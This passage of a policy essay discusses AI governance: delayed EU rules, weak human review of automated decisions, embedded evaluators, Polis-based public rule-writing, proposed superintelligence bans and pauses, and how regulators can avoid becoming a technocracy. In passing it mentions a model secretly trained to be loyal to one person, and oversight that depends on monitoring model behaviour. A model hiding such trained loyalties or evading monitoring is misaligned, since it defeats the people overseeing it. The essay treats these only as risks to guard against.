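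Europeans can't rely on any of this yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but in July it postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission explained that the technical standards companies need were late, but the delay also gives firms an extra sixteen months to build their operations around systems that don't comply.

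In 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 because he thought it was too broad. The ban should stop a program from dismissing a warehouse worker with no manager involved. But it has the same weakness as Article 22, because an employer can comply by having a manager approve fifty dismissals in a morning with little review of each.

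Evidence on how well people review machines' output is mostly discouraging. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

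More accurate machines could make human reviewers worse at catching errors, because reviewers would have less to find, and people who rarely find anything stop looking carefully. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

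Reviewers do better when they have information that the machine lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made the program display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they could also see the family's records and what the caller had said.

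Laws could therefore require agencies to test the reviewers as well as the machines. Airports already add fake images of weapons to baggage scans to keep staff alert and measure how many they catch. A welfare office could likewise put known errors into the queue and publish the share its staff found. It would also have to give staff enough time to review each case. If an agency made a million decisions a year and a person spent twenty minutes on each, it would need about 200 full-time reviewers. That would be a lot to spend on checking parking fines, but a reasonable amount for deciding who loses a disability benefit.

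### Outsiders in the laboratory

A reviewer in a welfare office can overrule a model's answers one at a time, but can't see why the developer trained it to answer as it does. Outside auditors could find out, at least in part, by examining the company's records and running their own tests. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, could also notice things missing from the records, such as a team skipping a test to meet a deadline.

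In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. In November its chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the evaluators had started work. By then OpenAI had what the blogger Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*).

Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to similar steps: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. No court can enforce the accord. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

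A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace an uncooperative one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

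Amodei now wants a law for AI too. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Evaluators who work beside the same colleagues for years may start to adopt the company's views. America's nuclear regulator has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It pays them itself and moves them to another plant after seven years at most.

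Evaluators would be most useful to people who fear a technical elite if they looked for abuses that a company hides, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to one person. Evaluators can do much less about power that a company exercises openly. A company could pass every audit while its products put millions of people out of work and its profits paid for election campaigns.

### Spreading AI instead

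Drago and Laine would rather have many people own and direct AI than have inspectors watch the few who do. They propose averting catastrophes, spreading AI widely and making governments more democratic.

One proposal is to start by preventing catastrophes. The reasoning is that a frightened public would hand control of AI to a few people after a disaster. The proposal would make disasters less likely by building defences against them rather than restricting access to AI. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Cities would monitor sewage for new diseases, and programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Governments would pay for this on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

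For the next few years, they want companies to build cheap tools that keep a person in charge. They warn of a stage when an AI worker costs about $20,000 a year, which is cheap for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most people who might compete with that company. Open models and affordable computers would shorten this stage. In the longer run, they imagine that everyone has an AI agent that shares their knowledge and taste and earns money for them. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets, running companies or sitting on boards.

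Customers seem to have little reason to pay for most of these agents. If a million people's agents run on the same model, a customer who needs a contract checked will choose the cheapest, and competition will push the price down to the cost of computing. An agent could earn more only if its owner knew something that other owners didn't. A fisherman who knows his bay might do well for a while, until sensors record what he knows. Drago and Laine accept that augmentation won't last indefinitely, but reply that the extra years give people time to acquire property and pass laws, and that waiting for a permanent solution would waste that time.

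Spreading AI also spreads the means to do harm. If defences against engineered viruses take ten years to build and models that help design such viruses take two, the plan leaves people without those defences for eight dangerous years. Auditors could help by testing whether a model is safe to release widely. Drago and Laine object to a central body that controls the technology, but a rule requiring independent tests of the most dangerous capabilities would not need one.

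Their democratic reforms are more conventional. They want limits on campaign money, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures, so that a president with AI can't act before anyone can stop him. They also suggest using AI to track which companies lobbied for which clause of a bill, which journalists could start doing now.

### Asking the public

Polis, the software that Taiwan has used to find agreement, lets people take part in writing rules between elections. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They can't reply to statements, which leaves little room for insults. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then draws a map that places people who voted alike close together, and divides them into groups.

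Next it looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

p = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted),

and multiplies the groups' results. Suppose a city has a group of 900 taxi passengers and a group of 100 drivers. One statement has the support of 95 per cent of passengers and 10 per cent of drivers, and another has the support of 70 per cent of each. In an ordinary vote the first gets 86.5 per cent and wins. In Polis it scores about 0.10 and the other about 0.49, so the larger group can't succeed by ignoring the smaller one.

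In 2015 vTaiwan, a volunteer-run project with government support, used Polis to discuss Uber, whose unlicensed drivers were undercutting taxis. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides backed proposals on insurance, licences and fair competition. Officials then discussed these proposals with Uber and the taxi companies in a meeting that anyone could watch online. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that customers could book through an app. Uber left Taiwan for two months in 2017 over heavy fines, then came back and worked with licensed car-hire firms. By 2018 vTaiwan had covered about two dozen issues, and its organisers reported that most had led to some government action. But ministers did not have to follow the results, and the project lost momentum afterwards.

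Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, used the same software in 2023 to let the public write rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers compiled the statements that had support across groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and about half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one small model on each constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and that the public's model showed less social bias.

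This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI system, though the researchers helped by removing, merging and rewording statements. But such an exercise guarantees the public little influence. Anthropic later used one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models, and could have used none. A law could require developers to adopt the results of a public process or explain in public why they refused, as many governments must when they reject the advice of an official inquiry. Organisers would also need to check that participants are real people, because anyone can now create convincing fake ones in large numbers.

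Anthropic's participants were deciding how a chatbot should behave. Nobody asked them whether the company should build a more powerful one.

### Slowing down or stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it, as have more than 100,000 others. The Statement is relevant to technocracy because it requires public support, so even a proof of safety would not entitle companies to go ahead. But it does not specify how to measure that support, or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden system.

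Campaigners have since turned to legislation. In September 2026, American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. A permanent ban is stricter than the Statement because it would still apply if scientists and the public both changed their minds, though a later Congress could repeal it.

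In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for improving models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He rejects a ban or a pause, and in his second essay he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. His most specific idea is a speed limit on using AI to build its successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

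A 90-day wait would allow at most four such steps a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own rule. The wait would give people time to study each model, but it would not limit how much better each model could be than the last, so four very large steps would be legal. Amodei's proposal addresses this with another rule, which would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

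Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company has to race towards superintelligence to influence its rivals. Dario's essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors could lose a great deal from a real halt. But the delay presumably cost Anthropic something, whereas signing an accord does not.

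A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with reliable ways to monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones.

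It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A lower figure means better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one laboratory. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Much recent progress has come from such reasoning, so a model could become far more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity. OpenAI also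 doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

A single country's law would not bind its rivals, so some researchers want a treaty that controls the hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one group describe a "hardwired pause", in which countries would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Training a model well beyond today's would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months, which would be hard to hide.

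The group thinks a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the resources needed to reach a given level of ability kept halving every eight months, the rate that Goldstein and Salib cite for training costs, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,700 after five years and nine after ten. A pause would also slow research on efficiency, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The plan would do little for workers, since approved models could go on replacing them. Companies with approved models would also be safe from new competitors while the pause lasted.

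Other critics reject the whole idea. A technologist writing in Persuasion argues that intelligence is no more measurable than beauty, that self-improvement always levels off, and that a ban could deprive the world of vaccines AI might design. He prefers clear government standards and independent testing. He is right that a law can't just forbid "more intelligence than a human", but it could forbid specific abilities that testers can check, such as designing a better model without human help. Self-improvement probably does level off eventually, but that is little comfort if it levels off far above what people can do.

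A treaty does not look close. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so a national law is more likely than before, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house.

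### Would the regulator be a technocracy?

Most of these rules need officials who understand AI well enough to inspect it and are powerful enough to stop some of the richest companies in the world. Those officials would also be a small technical elite. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei's plan, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that the plan discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects large companies to write the rules in ways that small ones can't afford to follow.

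Drago and Laine make the same objection to a global pause. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed an international body that could overrule individual countries and decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. PauseAI concedes that such a body might become a "single point of failure". Drago and Laine compare plans like this to Lenin's promise that the revolutionary state would wither away.

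That comparison fits some plans much better than others. An agency that can only refuse permission has narrow power, like a food inspector who can close a restaurant but can't decide what everyone eats. A government project that took over the leading laboratories would both own the world's most capable systems and judge whether they were safe. It could use them against its opponents, and no outsider could inspect it. The most important safeguard is therefore to keep the power to stop AI separate from the power to use it. A regulator could run models to test them, but the law should forbid it to use them for anything else.

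Even a narrow regulator could drift towards technocracy. An elected parliament can overrule its officials, but it is unlikely to use that power if legislators can't follow the officials' reasoning and feel they have to accept it. Splitting the regulator's work would help. Experts could estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster and how many lives its discoveries might save, while elected representatives, or a jury of citizens chosen by lot, could decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

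The agency should also have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Usually only a company that has been refused approval has both the money and the motive to sue, which pushes regulators towards approving. The law could therefore let citizens challenge approvals as well. The agency's powers could lapse every five years unless the legislature renewed them. This would stop a temporary emergency from becoming permanent rule by experts, though it would also let companies time their lobbying around each renewal.

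Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and propose dividing power over AI among many institutions, on the model of federalism. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and businesses, and want each to check the others. Giving an AI system a place in a constitution seems unwise while its developer can retrain it, because the developer, which already has a place as a business, would gain a second. But their case for several regulators does not depend on treating AI systems as a centre of power. For example, American states could keep stricter rules than the federal government's. Zvi notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

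Dividing the power to approve models between agencies lets fewer dangerous models through, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose two agencies must both approve a model, and each wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten and wrongly blocks one safe model in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, both will approve the same dangerous model only 1 per cent of the time, but together they will block 19 per cent of safe models, some of which might have helped cure diseases. The gain in safety disappears if both agencies rely on the same test results from the same company.

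All these safeguards depend on a parliament and courts above the regulator, and an international body has neither. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites and report what they find but can't close a reactor. Decisions stay with national governments, some of which answer to voters. Many of these inspections depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries may leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty that didn't allow withdrawal might constrain such a state more, but the citizens of every other member would also lose the right to vote to leave.
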